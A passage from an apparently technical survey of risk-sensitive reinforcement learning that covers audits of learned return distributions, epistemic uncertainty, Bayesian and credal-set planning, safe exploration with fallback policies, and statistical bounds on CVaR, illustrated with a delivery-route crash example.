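Averaging five networks helped a little, because errors that differ between networks partly cancel. The share of trade-offs refuted fell from 95 to 81 per cent in Breakout and from 95 to 57 per cent in Asterix, but only from 100 to 98 per cent in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games. Averaging cannot remove errors the networks share or add information that none of them has.

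Prasad also tried recalibration, which uses states with known answers to learn a rule for correcting each predicted excess. The rule can shrink or stretch the predictions but cannot reverse their order. This worked well in the corridor because larger predictions corresponded to larger trade-offs. In MinAtar the refuted share fell, for example from 82 to 23 per cent in Breakout, but only because the rule shrank the top predictions to 12–22 per cent of their original size. Predicting almost no trade-off is correct where none exists, but it gives a cautious agent no basis for choosing a safer action.

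A perfectly calibrated prediction can still be useless for a decision. Suppose that one of two roads is icy each day, with equal probability, and that a trip has a 4 per cent chance of a crash on the icy road and no chance on the other. A model that always predicts 2 per cent for both roads is calibrated, since 2 per cent of the trips with that prediction end in a crash. But it gives the driver no reason to choose one road over the other, whereas a driver who could see the ice would avoid every crash by taking the clear road.

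More accurate distributions do not guarantee better decisions either. Prasad retrained QR-DQN networks on the true returns from some of the audited states. In the other states, the average distance between the predicted and true distributions fell from 2.13 to 1.12, but the share of predicted trade-offs that were refuted rose slightly, from 25 to 33 per cent. Comparing two actions depends on a small difference between their distributions, and the remaining errors can easily exceed it.

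### How far the conclusion reaches

The networks did about as well as chance at placing their largest predictions, despite the high refutation rates. Prasad randomly shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states, keeping each prediction's size and rank, and repeated the tests. On average, the audit refuted 81 per cent of the top predictions after shuffling, compared with 79 per cent before.

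The near-zero correlations are weak evidence for a similar reason. If almost no state has a real trade-off, the measured excess is mostly noise, and nothing the network predicts could correlate with it. MinAtar therefore shows that these networks produce false alarms, but it does not show that they would miss real dangers. False alarms still matter, because a cautious agent may give up reward to avoid a risk that does not exist. The case that matters most for safety falls between MinAtar and the corridor, with real risk that develops over many steps and is not displayed to the agent. Prasad acknowledges that no test with known answers covers this case.

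The lack of real trade-offs may come partly from comparing single moves. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and Meger (2024) proved that as decisions become more frequent, the return distributions of different actions converge to that of the policy itself. One move in a fast game changes little if the next can undo it. Larger commitments, such as choosing a road, could differ much more in risk.

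Prasad also audited one ready-made QR-DQN agent for each of two full Atari games. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only two of 14 in Seaquest, and confirmed none in either game. Both agents had trained without the random repetition of actions that the audit added, which makes this test weaker. The study does not cover robots or agents that plan with a learned model of the world.

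Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, froze trained policies for four simulated robots and compared the learned distributions with simulated returns. The standard deviation of IQN's distributions was 1.2 to 11 times the true one. Its central 80 per cent intervals contained only 5 to 46 per cent of the simulated returns, because the predicted means were off. With the means aligned, the same intervals contained 85 to 100 per cent, so they were too wide. The comparison did not test whether IQN ranked the risks of different actions correctly. Haußmann and Kandemir's own method matched the shape of the true distributions better on all four robots, but its average return was about the same as that of an agent without a learned distribution.

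Results are better when the learning problem is easier. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on repeated fresh samples of the target returns. Both IQN and C51 found the best policy for CVaR at α = 0.1 in a machine-replacement problem. Groom and colleagues also froze a policy for a robotic manipulation task and compared the distributions learned by several methods with simulated returns for 1,578 state–action pairs. C51 was the most accurate, with a typical Wasserstein distance of 12.2, compared with 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for Value Flows, a newer method. Yet Value Flows had the highest success rate of all the methods on one group of puzzle tasks. Success rates in such benchmarks therefore cannot replace a direct check of the distribution.

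That check is cheap in a simulator that can restart from any saved state. Prasad's training and audits on MinAtar and the corridor cost less than nine dollars in computing time. The same check isn't possible on a physical vehicle, because its operator cannot return it to the same moment in traffic 2,000 times.

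## When the agent does not know how the world works

A log of 50 trips without a crash can make the short route look perfectly safe, because the crash probability that best fits the log is zero. A cautious agent has to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty to allow for this error.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains when the agent knows every probability exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of those probabilities, and more data can reduce it. In a Markov decision process, an agent with only aleatoric uncertainty knows the rewards and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), but cannot predict which state will come next. An agent with epistemic uncertainty does not know P, so it has to consider several theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment works.

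### Two coins

Suppose an agent can bet on either of two coins, winning 1 on heads and losing 1 on tails. It knows that the first coin is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the agent cannot see which. For a single toss, each coin returns 1 or −1 with probability one half each, so both bets have mean 0 and get the same score under any risk measure that depends only on the return distribution.

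Over ten tosses, the two coins carry different risks. With the fair coin, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing every toss, and its total return has a CVaR of −5.3 at α = 0.1. With the trick coin, the chance of losing every toss is one half, and the CVaR is −10. For the agent, the trick coin's tosses are not independent, because they all depend on the same unknown fact.

The trick coin becomes the more attractive bet if the agent can stop at any time. One toss reveals which coin it is. An agent that continues only after heads wins 10 or loses 1, for a mean of 4.5. The agent learns nothing from tossing the fair coin, and no stopping rule raises the mean above 0.

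*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of coins to show that tests of single predictions cannot distinguish such beliefs. It also gives an example where the difference changes a decision. A service recommends two films to a viewer of unknown type. One film suits the first type almost perfectly, another suits the second type, and each has a 0.5 chance of pleasing a random viewer. Two milder films each have a 0.62 chance. A service that scores films one at a time picks the milder pair, and more than a tenth of viewers like neither film. Almost every viewer would like one film from the other pair.

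If an agent merges its theories into one average prediction, its epistemic uncertainty is "averaged out", in the words of *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019).

### Splitting the variance

A standard identity divides the variance of the return between the two sources:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | theory)] + Var(E[G | theory]).

The first term is the average of the variances that the theories predict, and it measures uncertainty due to chance. The second is the variance of the mean returns they predict, and it measures uncertainty due to the agent's ignorance. For one toss, the sum is 1 + 0 for the fair coin and 0 + 1 for the trick coin.

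Now suppose the operator thinks that the crash probability on the short route is either 0 or 0.04, with equal probability. The average is still 0.02. Under the first theory, the return is always 10. Under the second, it has a mean of 6 and a variance of 384. Chance therefore contributes 192 and ignorance contributes 4, which add up to the familiar 196. Ignorance looks negligible, but its share grows with the number of trips:

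| Trips | Variance of the total from chance | From ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 4 |
| 48 | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| 1,000 | 192,000 | 4,000,000 |

This weakens the argument that a large operator can rely on averages. Over a thousand trips, random variation between trips averages out, but uncertainty about how the world works does not. The average return per trip will settle near 10 or near 6, not 8, and if it is 6, the detour's 7 would have been better. Finding out first would let the operator choose the better road, raising the expected return per trip from 8 to 8.5.

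### Three ways to represent ignorance

Each common representation comes with its own decision rule:

- A posterior gives every theory a probability in light of the data. The agent applies a risk measure to the return distribution averaged over all the theories, or to the theories' mean returns.
- An ensemble is a handful of separately trained models of the environment. The agent simulates a plan in all of them, then averages the results or subtracts a penalty where they disagree.
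- A set of plausible models has no weights. The agent scores each policy by the worst model in the set and picks the policy with the best such score.

The first needs a prior, which gives the probability of each theory before the agent sees any data, while the last needs only a rule for deciding which models to keep.

### A posterior over theories

Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the operator with two theories, 50 trips without a crash have probability 1 under the harmless theory and 0.96^50, or about 0.13, under the dangerous one. The posterior probability of the dangerous theory is then 0.13/1.13, or about 0.115, and the probability of a crash on the next trip is 0.0046. At α = 0.1, the short route has a CVaR of 5.4, compared with 10 under the best-fitting estimate,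 so the agent takes the detour.

To plan many steps ahead with a posterior, the agent adds the history of the run to the state, because the history determines the posterior. This produces a Bayes-adaptive decision process, whose transition probabilities are known because they are averages over the theories. A plan can then include actions whose main benefit is information. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

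Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, optimise the CVaR of the total return in such a process. They use the adversary that distorts probabilities to show that this guards against both kinds of uncertainty. The adversary can make bad theories more likely and bad events more likely within each theory, as long as the factors by which it changes the probabilities along any run multiply to at most 1/α. With α = 0.1 and the operator's original equal probabilities, it can double the probability of the dangerous theory, from 0.5 to 1, and multiply the crash probability under that theory by five, from 0.04 to 0.2. The mean return is then −10, the same CVaR as for a known crash probability of 0.02. Because a single limit covers both distortions, a designer cannot set the two kinds of caution separately.

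Their planner treats the problem as a game against this adversary and searches a tree of possible futures, concentrating on promising branches. In one test, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 and can place up to six bets. The chance of winning is unknown, but its average under the prior is 10/11. If the agent assumed the chance was exactly 10/11, it would calculate the probability of six straight losses as one in 1.8 million. Under the full prior, that probability is about one in 54, because the odds may be poor on every bet, as with the trick coin.

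In a betting game with α = 0.03, a planner that used the average probability lost everything in its worst 3 per cent of games, for a CVaR of 0. Rigter and colleagues' planner had a CVaR of 9.98 and a mean of 10.00, so it hardly bet at all. A risk-neutral planner, which maximised the mean, earned 59.36 on average, also with a CVaR of 0. In a second test, a car crossed a city with unknown travel times. At α = 0.2, Rigter and colleagues' planner had a CVaR of 27.76, compared with 20.42 for planning with average probabilities, but its mean return was about a quarter lower than the risk-neutral planner's.

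The planner extends a method with a changing risk level that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015. Hau and colleagues later showed that neither that method nor its Bayesian extension is guaranteed to find the best policy, even with unlimited computing time. Their result does not affect the account of CVaR for a fixed policy or the measured returns, which come from 2,000 simulated runs of each planner.

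*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) applies caution only to uncertainty that comes from missing information. In one version, the agent computes the mean return under each theory and averages the worst fraction α of those means. With crash probabilities of 0 and 0.04, the means are 10 and 6, so at α = 0.1 the short route scores 6 and the agent takes the detour. If the operator knew that the crash probability was 0.02, the same rule would score the short route at 8 and the agent would take it. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis defend this focus for autonomous driving, where they consider the systems nearly deterministic and attribute most uncertainty to missing information. That may be true of the vehicle's mechanics, but it is less plausible for pedestrians. In their option-pricing experiment, the CVaR version was overly cautious.

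### Learned models of the environment

A robot's environment has far too many states for a short list of theories, so model-based methods learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. An early method that took the model's uncertainty seriously was PILCO, published by Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen in 2011. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy on the real system and record what happens.
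2. Fit a Gaussian process to the recorded transitions. This statistical model gives each prediction a margin of error, which widens away from the data.
3. Predict the distribution of states over a whole run, carrying the margin of error forward and approximating the result at each step with a normal distribution.
4. Calculate the expected cost of the run and how it changes with the policy's settings, then improve the policy and return to step 1.

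Carrying the error forward stops the policy from relying on predictions where the model has no data. But PILCO treats the model's errors at successive steps as unrelated noise, even though a model can be wrong in the same way at every step.

PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which copes better with large amounts of data. It works as follows:

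1. Train several networks on different random resamples of the recorded data. Each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. In the current state, propose many sequences of actions.
3. Simulate each sequence several times, drawing every next state from a network's predicted distribution.
4. Average the rewards, shift the proposals towards the best sequences and repeat.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the new state.

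PETS represents chance by the variance each network predicts, and ignorance by the differences between networks. In one version, each simulated run stays with the same network, so that network's errors persist from step to step. In another, the run may switch networks at every step, which treats ignorance as chance. PILCO and PETS both use uncertainty to predict better, but they optimise the average outcome, so they are not cautious by design.

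An agent that uses only the ensemble's average loses the distinction again. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, notes that the average is the same whether all members are undecided or each is certain but they disagree.

The members of an ensemble can also agree where ignorance is greatest. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position* that an ensemble measures disagreement among the hypotheses it contains and cannot detect a missing one, so all its members may be confident and wrong. They trained five networks to recognise animals and vehicles, then added photographs of house numbers to the test. Epistemic uncertainty, which they measured by entropy instead of variance, was not systematically higher for these unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. The estimates of ignorance and chance also rose and fell together, so a designer should not assume that an ensemble's estimate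 of ignorance is unaffected by chance.

### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Some recent methods use a learned model to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER, which starts with a mediocre but safe fallback policy, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. It keeps a set of plausible models, defined as all those within a certain margin of the average prediction. Before each action, it checks whether

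cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the fallback < d,

where d is the budget for the total discounted cost of the run. If the check fails, the fallback takes over. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, the agent may try an action with a pessimistic future cost of 2.5 but not one with 3.5.

Finding the worst model in the set exactly is too hard, so SOOPER simulates the average model and adds a penalty to the cost at each step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. Each simulated training run ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would still collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can do better safely. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain places, which encourages it to collect data that shrinks the set of plausible models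 and permits more actions.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every training run stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe under every initially plausible model, that the true dynamics lie within the margins with that probability, and that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they can change. The probability 1 − δ accounts only for errors in the model. Randomness within the model is averaged over, so the cost actually incurred in a run can still exceed the budget.

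In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. It earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward without breaking the limit. These experiments used an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The results are good evidence that the method works on such tasks, but nobody has shown that the ensemble meets the theorem's conditions.

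*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) keeps a policy safe under every model that is still plausible while planning optimistically to reach informative states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a backup policy to intervene and proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

### A shortcut with no recorded crash

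SOOPER is pessimistic about the model but neutral about chance. Löhr and colleagues combine pessimism about the model with CVaR. They call a theory plausible if the probability it gives to the data is at least λ times the probability given by the best-fitting theory. The plausible theories form a credal set. If a road has had k trips and no crash, the best fit is a crash probability of 0, and the set contains every p with

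(1 − p)^k ≥ λ, or p ≤ 1 − λ^(1/k).

With λ = 0.15, the highest plausible crash probability on the short delivery route is 0.85 after 1 trip, 0.21 after 8, 0.09 after 20 and 0.037 after 50. After 50 trips, the route's worst plausible mean is 6.3 and its worst plausible CVaR at α = 0.1 is −27, so the detour is better on both measures.

Their driving experiment tests the idea on a small grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, reaching the goal adds 40, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. A shortcut of eight moves crosses three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, so about 27 per cent of drives crash. Its mean return is still 20.4, while a detour of 26 moves always returns 14. The agent plans from a fixed record that covers every safe cell 1,000 times and every hazard cell between 1 and 50 times. Löhr and colleagues generated 150 such records for each amount of data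 and drove each planned route 1,000 times.

The first of three agents maximised the mean under the best-fitting probabilities and nearly always drove through the hazard. The second used the same probabilities but minimised risk, measured by CVaR at α = 0.1. It also drove through the hazard as long as the data contained no crash there, because its estimated distribution had no bad tail. The third used CVaR with the credal set and never crashed, whatever the amount of data.

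The danger was harder to detect on a larger map, where the direct route crossed twelve hazard cells, each with a crash probability of only 0.012. With 90 observations of each hazard cell, the CVaR agent without a credal set still took the dangerous route for 73 per cent of the records. It became reliably safe only at 167 observations. The agent with the credal set took the detour from the first observation.

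The credal set alone would protect the agent only while data are scarce. As data accumulate, the set shrinks towards the true crash probability of 0.1, at which the shortcut has the better mean. An agent that maximised the worst plausible mean would therefore end up taking the shortcut and crashing in 27 per cent of drives. Löhr and colleagues did not run this agent, but the result follows from their figures. An agent that uses CVaR still avoids the shortcut at that stage, because the worst tenth of drives on it all end in a crash.

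### When every road looks dangerous

Worst-case rules have a reputation for being too cautious. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter warns that they may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one. The driving experiment avoids this partly because it was designed with a harmless detour that the record covers thoroughly. Even so, the highest plausible crash probability for the whole detour is 0.046.

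If the record contained only eight crash-free visits to each cell on the map, that figure would rise to 0.997 for the detour and 0.81 for the shortcut. The long, safe road would look worse than the short, dangerous one because it has more cells. If the agent were allowed to stay parked, it would, and it would never collect the data that could change its estimates. A fallback policy with known risks could prevent this, but someone has to supply it.

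Lowering λ makes the problem worse. As λ approaches 0, every theory becomes plausible and the data no longer matter. In Löhr and colleagues' tests on medical images, the predictions then drifted towards equal probabilities for every diagnosis. This kept the worst losses low but made the average loss much worse.

Caution raises the mean cost less if the credal set is wide only where data are missing. In a simulated triage task, Löhr and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to sending a patient with sepsis home and 8 to putting a healthy patient in intensive care. Their credal method reduced the CVaR of the cost from 10.2 to 6.7, while the mean cost rose from 1.63 to 1.97. With a cruder credal set, built from an ensemble, the mean cost was about three times the original 1.63 because the agent sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

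### When the prior rules out the danger

A posterior keeps far-fetched theories from stopping the agent from acting by giving them little weight, but that weight depends on the prior. Suppose the delivery operator had started with a probability of only 0.01 for the dangerous theory. The predicted crash probability would be 0.0004 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 9.6, so the agent would take the short route with no trips in its log. The first crash would correct the belief, but someone might already have been hurt. Rigter and colleagues drew every test environment from the agent's own prior, so their results do not show how the agent performs when its prior is wrong.

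A credal set needs no prior, but its cutoff can also exclude the true value. If a road has a crash probability of 0.04 per trip, there is a 13 per cent chance of 50 trips without a crash. After those 50 trips, an agent with λ = 0.15 would discard the true value, because the highest probability it keeps is 0.037. A lower cutoff would keep the true value but make the agent more cautious everywhere else.

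Both approaches also depend on which theories the designer includes. In the driving experiment, each cell's crash probability can take any value but never changes. If a road becomes icy only in winter and the record covers only the summer, no cutoff or prior over fixed crash probabilities can represent the danger. Further summer trips will make the agent more confident that the road is safe.

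## Bounds computed from observed runs

An operator who trusts neither their prior nor their model can run a finished policy many times and use only the recorded returns to compute a risk bound, in the simplest cases just by counting. A risk bound is a limit on the true risk that holds with a stated probability 1 − δ under stated assumptions.

### Counting clean drives

Suppose each drive on a road ends in a crash with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n drives without a crash is then (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.02, this first falls below 0.05 at n = 149, where it is about 0.049. After 149 drives without a crash, we can therefore rule out a crash rate of 2 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, because a rate that high would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time.

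For other record lengths, solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives the highest crash rate that the record still allows:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ log(1/δ)/n.

At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so after n clean runs the upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. For the 50 clean trips that made the short route look perfectly safe, the bound is 5.8 per cent. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent increases the number of clean drives needed for a 2 per cent limit only from 149 to 228. A limit of one crash in 10,000 drives takes about 30,000 clean drives, even at 95 per cent confidence.

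If the record contains crashes, the limit is the value of p at which seeing that many crashes or fewer has probability δ. One crash in 50 trips gives a limit of 9.1 per cent, and 1,000 crashes in 50,000 trips give 2.1 per cent. Both records have a crash rate of 2 per cent, but the longer one gives a much tighter limit.

### What the 95 per cent describes

The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test rejects dangerous roads, not how likely a road that passes is to be safe. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 roads, each with a crash rate of 3 per cent. About 11 of them will produce 149 clean drives and pass. The test has performed as specified, since it passed far fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous roads, yet every road that passed is dangerous. The probability that a road with a clean record is safe also depends on how common safe roads are, so calculating it requires a prior.

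The operator also has to fix the number of drives in advance. If it restarts the count after every crash, a run of 149 clean drives proves nothing, because the operator will eventually get one on any road. At a crash rate of 2 per cent, this takes about 960 drives on average.

The assumption that runs are independent is usually the first to fail. Suppose again that one day in ten is icy and a fifth of icy trips end in a crash, so the overall crash rate is 0.02. A vehicle makes ten trips a day for 15 days. If the weather varied separately for each trip, the chance of a clean record would be just under 5 per cent. But trips on the same day share the weather, and about a fifth of 15-day periods have no icy days, so the chance of a clean record is 25 per cent, five times the stated error. Counting each day as one run makes the bound valid again but weaker, since 15 clean days only limit the share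 of days with a crash to 18 per cent.

### From crashes to CVaR

Counting limits the probability of an event, while CVaR also depends on how bad the event is. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved limits on the error of a CVaR computed from data. He worked with losses. For returns, the limit that matters for safety is

CVaR_α(true) ≥ CVaR_α(data) − (g_max − g_min) · √(5 log(3/δ) / (αn)),

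where g_min and g_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the n runs are independent and the returns have a continuous distribution.

The short route has only two possible returns, so suppose that tiny differences in fuel use make them continuous. Take α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and a record in which exactly 2 per cent of trips crashed. The CVaR of the data is −10, the same as the true value. After 1,000 runs Brown's margin is 45, which gives a lower limit of −55. After 10,000 runs the limit is −24.

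Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, found a method that is usually sharper and does not need continuity. For returns, it works as follows:

1. Compute ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the true probability of a return at or below any value g exceeds the observed share by at most ε. The guarantee covers all values of g at once, so it forms a band around the observed distribution. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.039.
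2. Take a probability of ε away from the best returns and move it to the worst possible return. No distribution inside the band is worse than this one. On the short route, the probability of −90 rises from 0.020 to 0.059.
3. Compute the CVaR of the altered distribution. The worst tenth now consists of 0.059 at −90 and 0.041 at 10, so the lower limit is (0.059 × (−90) + 0.041 × 10)/0.1 ≈ −49.

With 10,000 runs, ε shrinks to 0.012, the altered crash probability is 0.032 and the limit rises to −22.

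Moving probability the other way gives an upper limit on the short route's CVaR. After 1,000 runs, ε is larger than the observed crash rate, so the band includes a distribution with no crashes, and the upper limit is 10. This method therefore can't show from 1,000 runs, even with 20 crashes, that the short route has a worse CVaR than the detour, which always returns 7. After 10,000 runs it can, because the upper limit falls to 2.

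### Why the band is so wide

The band has the same width everywhere. After 1,000 runs it allows an error of 0.039 in every probability, although the observed share of a 2 per cent event typically differs from the true one by only about 0.004. An operator that cares about one kind of disaster can do better by counting. It fixes a threshold in advance, say 10, and treats every return below it as if it were −90. If 20 of 1,000 runs fall below 10, the counting method limits the true probability of such a return to 0.029, and the CVaR is at least

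(0.029 × (−90) + 0.071 × 10)/0.1 = −19.

The table compares the three lower limits at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, always with 2 per cent crashes in the record and a true CVaR of −10:

| Runs | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Counting returns below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −55 | −49 | −19 |
| 10,000 | −24 | −22 | −12 |
| 100,000 | −15 | −14 | −11 |

The choice between counting and the band can determine whether a test is practical. Suppose an operator wants to show that a new road, on which every recorded trip returned 10, has a better CVaR than the detour. Counting requires 998 such trips, while the band requires about 166,000. Counting works well here because every low return is a crash. On a road where most low returns are minor delays, treating each as a crash would be far too pessimistic, and the band would be the better tool.

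These limits assume a fixed policy, an assumption that can easily fail in reinforcement learning. If the agent keeps learning while it collects the runs, they come from many different policies, and the deployed policy may not be among them. Choosing the policy with the best measured CVaR causes a less obvious problem, because its score is probably partly due to luck. With 20 candidate policies, the operator can correct for this by using δ/20 for each, which lowers the limit after 1,000 runs from −49 to −65. Alternatively, the operator can choose a policy first and then test it on fresh runs.

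### Small α

Every method does worse when α is small, because only about αn of the runs fall in the tail. The band gives no information until ε is smaller than α, because until then the probability in doubt fills the whole tail and the bound is the worst possible return. At δ = 0.05, getting ε below α takes 150 runs for α = 0.1, about 15,000 for α = 0.01 and about 1.5 million for α = 0.001.

Brown's margin grows more slowly as α shrinks, in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α. On the short route, with 10,000 runs and α = 0.05, his limit is −50 and the band's is −54. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, say that Thomas and Learned-Miller's results are very sharp in practice but that the dependence on α is not the best possible. Thomas and Learned-Miller proved that one of their two limits is always tighter than Brown's. They also worked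 with losses, and for returns that limit is the upper one, which keeps a policy from looking more dangerous than it is. A safety case needs the lower limit, and neither method always gives the tighter one.

### The worst return nobody has seen

All the CVaR limits so far assume a worst possible return. The 2019 paper at first stated that its limit on high losses did not depend on the largest possible loss. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The limit does depend on the largest possible loss, but not on the smallest.

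An operator cannot learn the worst possible return from data alone. Suppose one trip in 1,000 on the short route causes a pile-up with a return of −10,000. There is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recorded trips contain no pile-up. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is about −110, but an operator that assumes a worst return of −90 may compute a lower limit of −49 from such a record. If it assumes −10,000 instead, the same record gives a limit of about −3,900, which is correct but too low to be of much use.

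The designer often knows the smallest possible reward, r_min, and then no discounted return can fall below r_min/(1 − γ). With a smallest reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, the lower bound is −100. This bound does not limit harm that the designer left out of the reward.

Some researchers replace the floor with an assumption about how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. In *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018), Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues assumed that the tail thins out at least as fast as that of a normal or an exponential distribution. They needed no such assumption for VaR, which doesn't depend on the size of the worst losses. Their CVaR result bounds only the chance that the estimated loss is too high, but a safety case needs a bound on the chance that it is too low. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends such results to distributions with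 heavier tails. It cuts off extreme values and assumes a limit on one of the distribution's moments (averages of powers of the outcome).

Mhammedi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind by constructing a second random quantity whose ordinary mean equals the CVaR, so that standard bounds on means apply. The adversary that distorts probabilities illustrates how this works. On the short route at α = 0.1, it multiplies the probability of a crash by 10 and that of an ordinary trip by 0.816. If we instead multiply the returns by these factors, they become −900 and 8.16, and their mean under the true probabilities is −10, which is the CVaR.

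All these tail assumptions concern outcomes missing from the record, so the record cannot confirm them. An engineer or an insurer can at least argue about whether a given floor is realistic.

### Bounds carried over from a simpler model

Sometimes the obstacle is computing time. A robot may have a detailed simulator that is too slow to run thousands of times before each decision, along with a cruder one that is fast. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, showed how to use the fast model without losing the guarantee. Suppose that, for every value g, the two models' probabilities of a return at or below g differ by at most η. For returns, and for η below α, their theorem then gives

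CVaR_α(detailed) ≥ (1 − η/α) · CVaR_{α−η}(simple) + (η/α) · g_min.

This moves the uncertain probability mass, η, to the worst possible return, just as the band method does with ε. Pariente and Indelman prove that the bounds of Thomas and Learned-Miller are a special case in which the recorded runs serve as the simple model. When the simple model is known only from n simulated runs, the two uncertainties add up to η + ε.

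Suppose a simple model of the short route gives the right crash probability, but its designers can only guarantee that η is at most 0.01. The lower limit is −32 with 10,000 simulated trips and would still be −20 with unlimited trips, because more simulation reduces only ε.

In their 2025 experiment, one normal distribution stood in for a mixture of five, all cut off at −1 and 1. Sampling from the simple distribution and computing both limits was about 3.2 times as fast as sampling from the mixture and estimating its CVaR. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, applied the idea to simulated robots that observe their surroundings through noisy sensors. They replaced a complex model of the sensors with a single normal distribution and compared a safe and a dangerous sequence of actions in three tasks, at α =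 0.5:

| Task | Speed-up | η, dangerous path | η, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating with position-dependent sensor noise | 20.9 times | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Finding and tagging an opponent | 8.9 times | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Pushing an object to a target | 7.6 times | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The speed-up was about five times for a neural-network policy in the navigation task. In every task, the limits separated the safe path from the dangerous one.

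The discrepancies are large, though. In the tagging task they exceed α, so the theorem gives only the worst possible return. At α = 0.1, which Pariente and Indelman also tested, they would exceed α in all three tasks. The limits can still separate the paths because the method may use the lowest and highest simulated returns in place of the true range. The paper's guarantee for this version holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(N/(N + 1) − η), where N is the number of simulated runs. At δ = 0.05 and η = 0.52, this lower bound is less than one half.

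Even this guarantee appears too strong. Suppose a road returns 10 with probability 0.999 and −90, for a crash, otherwise, and the simple model is exact, so η = 0. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 9. With 100 simulated runs, ε exceeds α, so the lower limit is the lowest simulated return. About nine times in ten, none of the runs includes a crash and the limit is 10, which is above the true CVaR. Under the formula, the limit should be correct with probability 0.94. The version with a known range does not have this problem.

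The discrepancy also grows with the length of the plan, because the bound adds up the differences at each step. A difference of 0.02 per step reaches α = 0.1 after five steps. Pariente and Indelman point out that growth can be slower in practice. In the navigation task, a robot that receives no observations in dark areas accumulates no sensor-model error there.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the detailed model still matches the real environment. The theorem connects two models, and the method estimates η by comparing them in advance at sampled states. If a sensor has become dirty since then, both models may be wrong in the same way, and η will not reflect the error.

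### Testing a new policy on old records

Running a new policy thousands of times is not always acceptable. A hospital may have records of treatments chosen under its current rules and want to know the risk of new rules before treating any patient under them. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's results from runs of the old one by giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have made more likely.

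Suppose an operator has 1,000 recorded trips, on which the vehicle chose between its two routes by tossing a coin. A new policy would take the short route 90 per cent of the time. Each recorded trip on the short route gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each detour a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 10 of the 500 short trips crashed and none of the detours did, the estimated crash rate of the new policy is 10 × 1.8/1,000 = 0.018. This matches the short route's crash rate of 0.02 multiplied by the 90 per cent of trips that would take it.

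The usual method applies the weights to the returns and estimates only their mean. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) applies them to the cumulative probabilities, which gives an estimate of the whole return distribution. VaR, CVaR or any other measure can be computed from that one estimate. Given a confidence band around the distribution, the lower limit on a risk measure is its lowest value among all the distributions inside the band.

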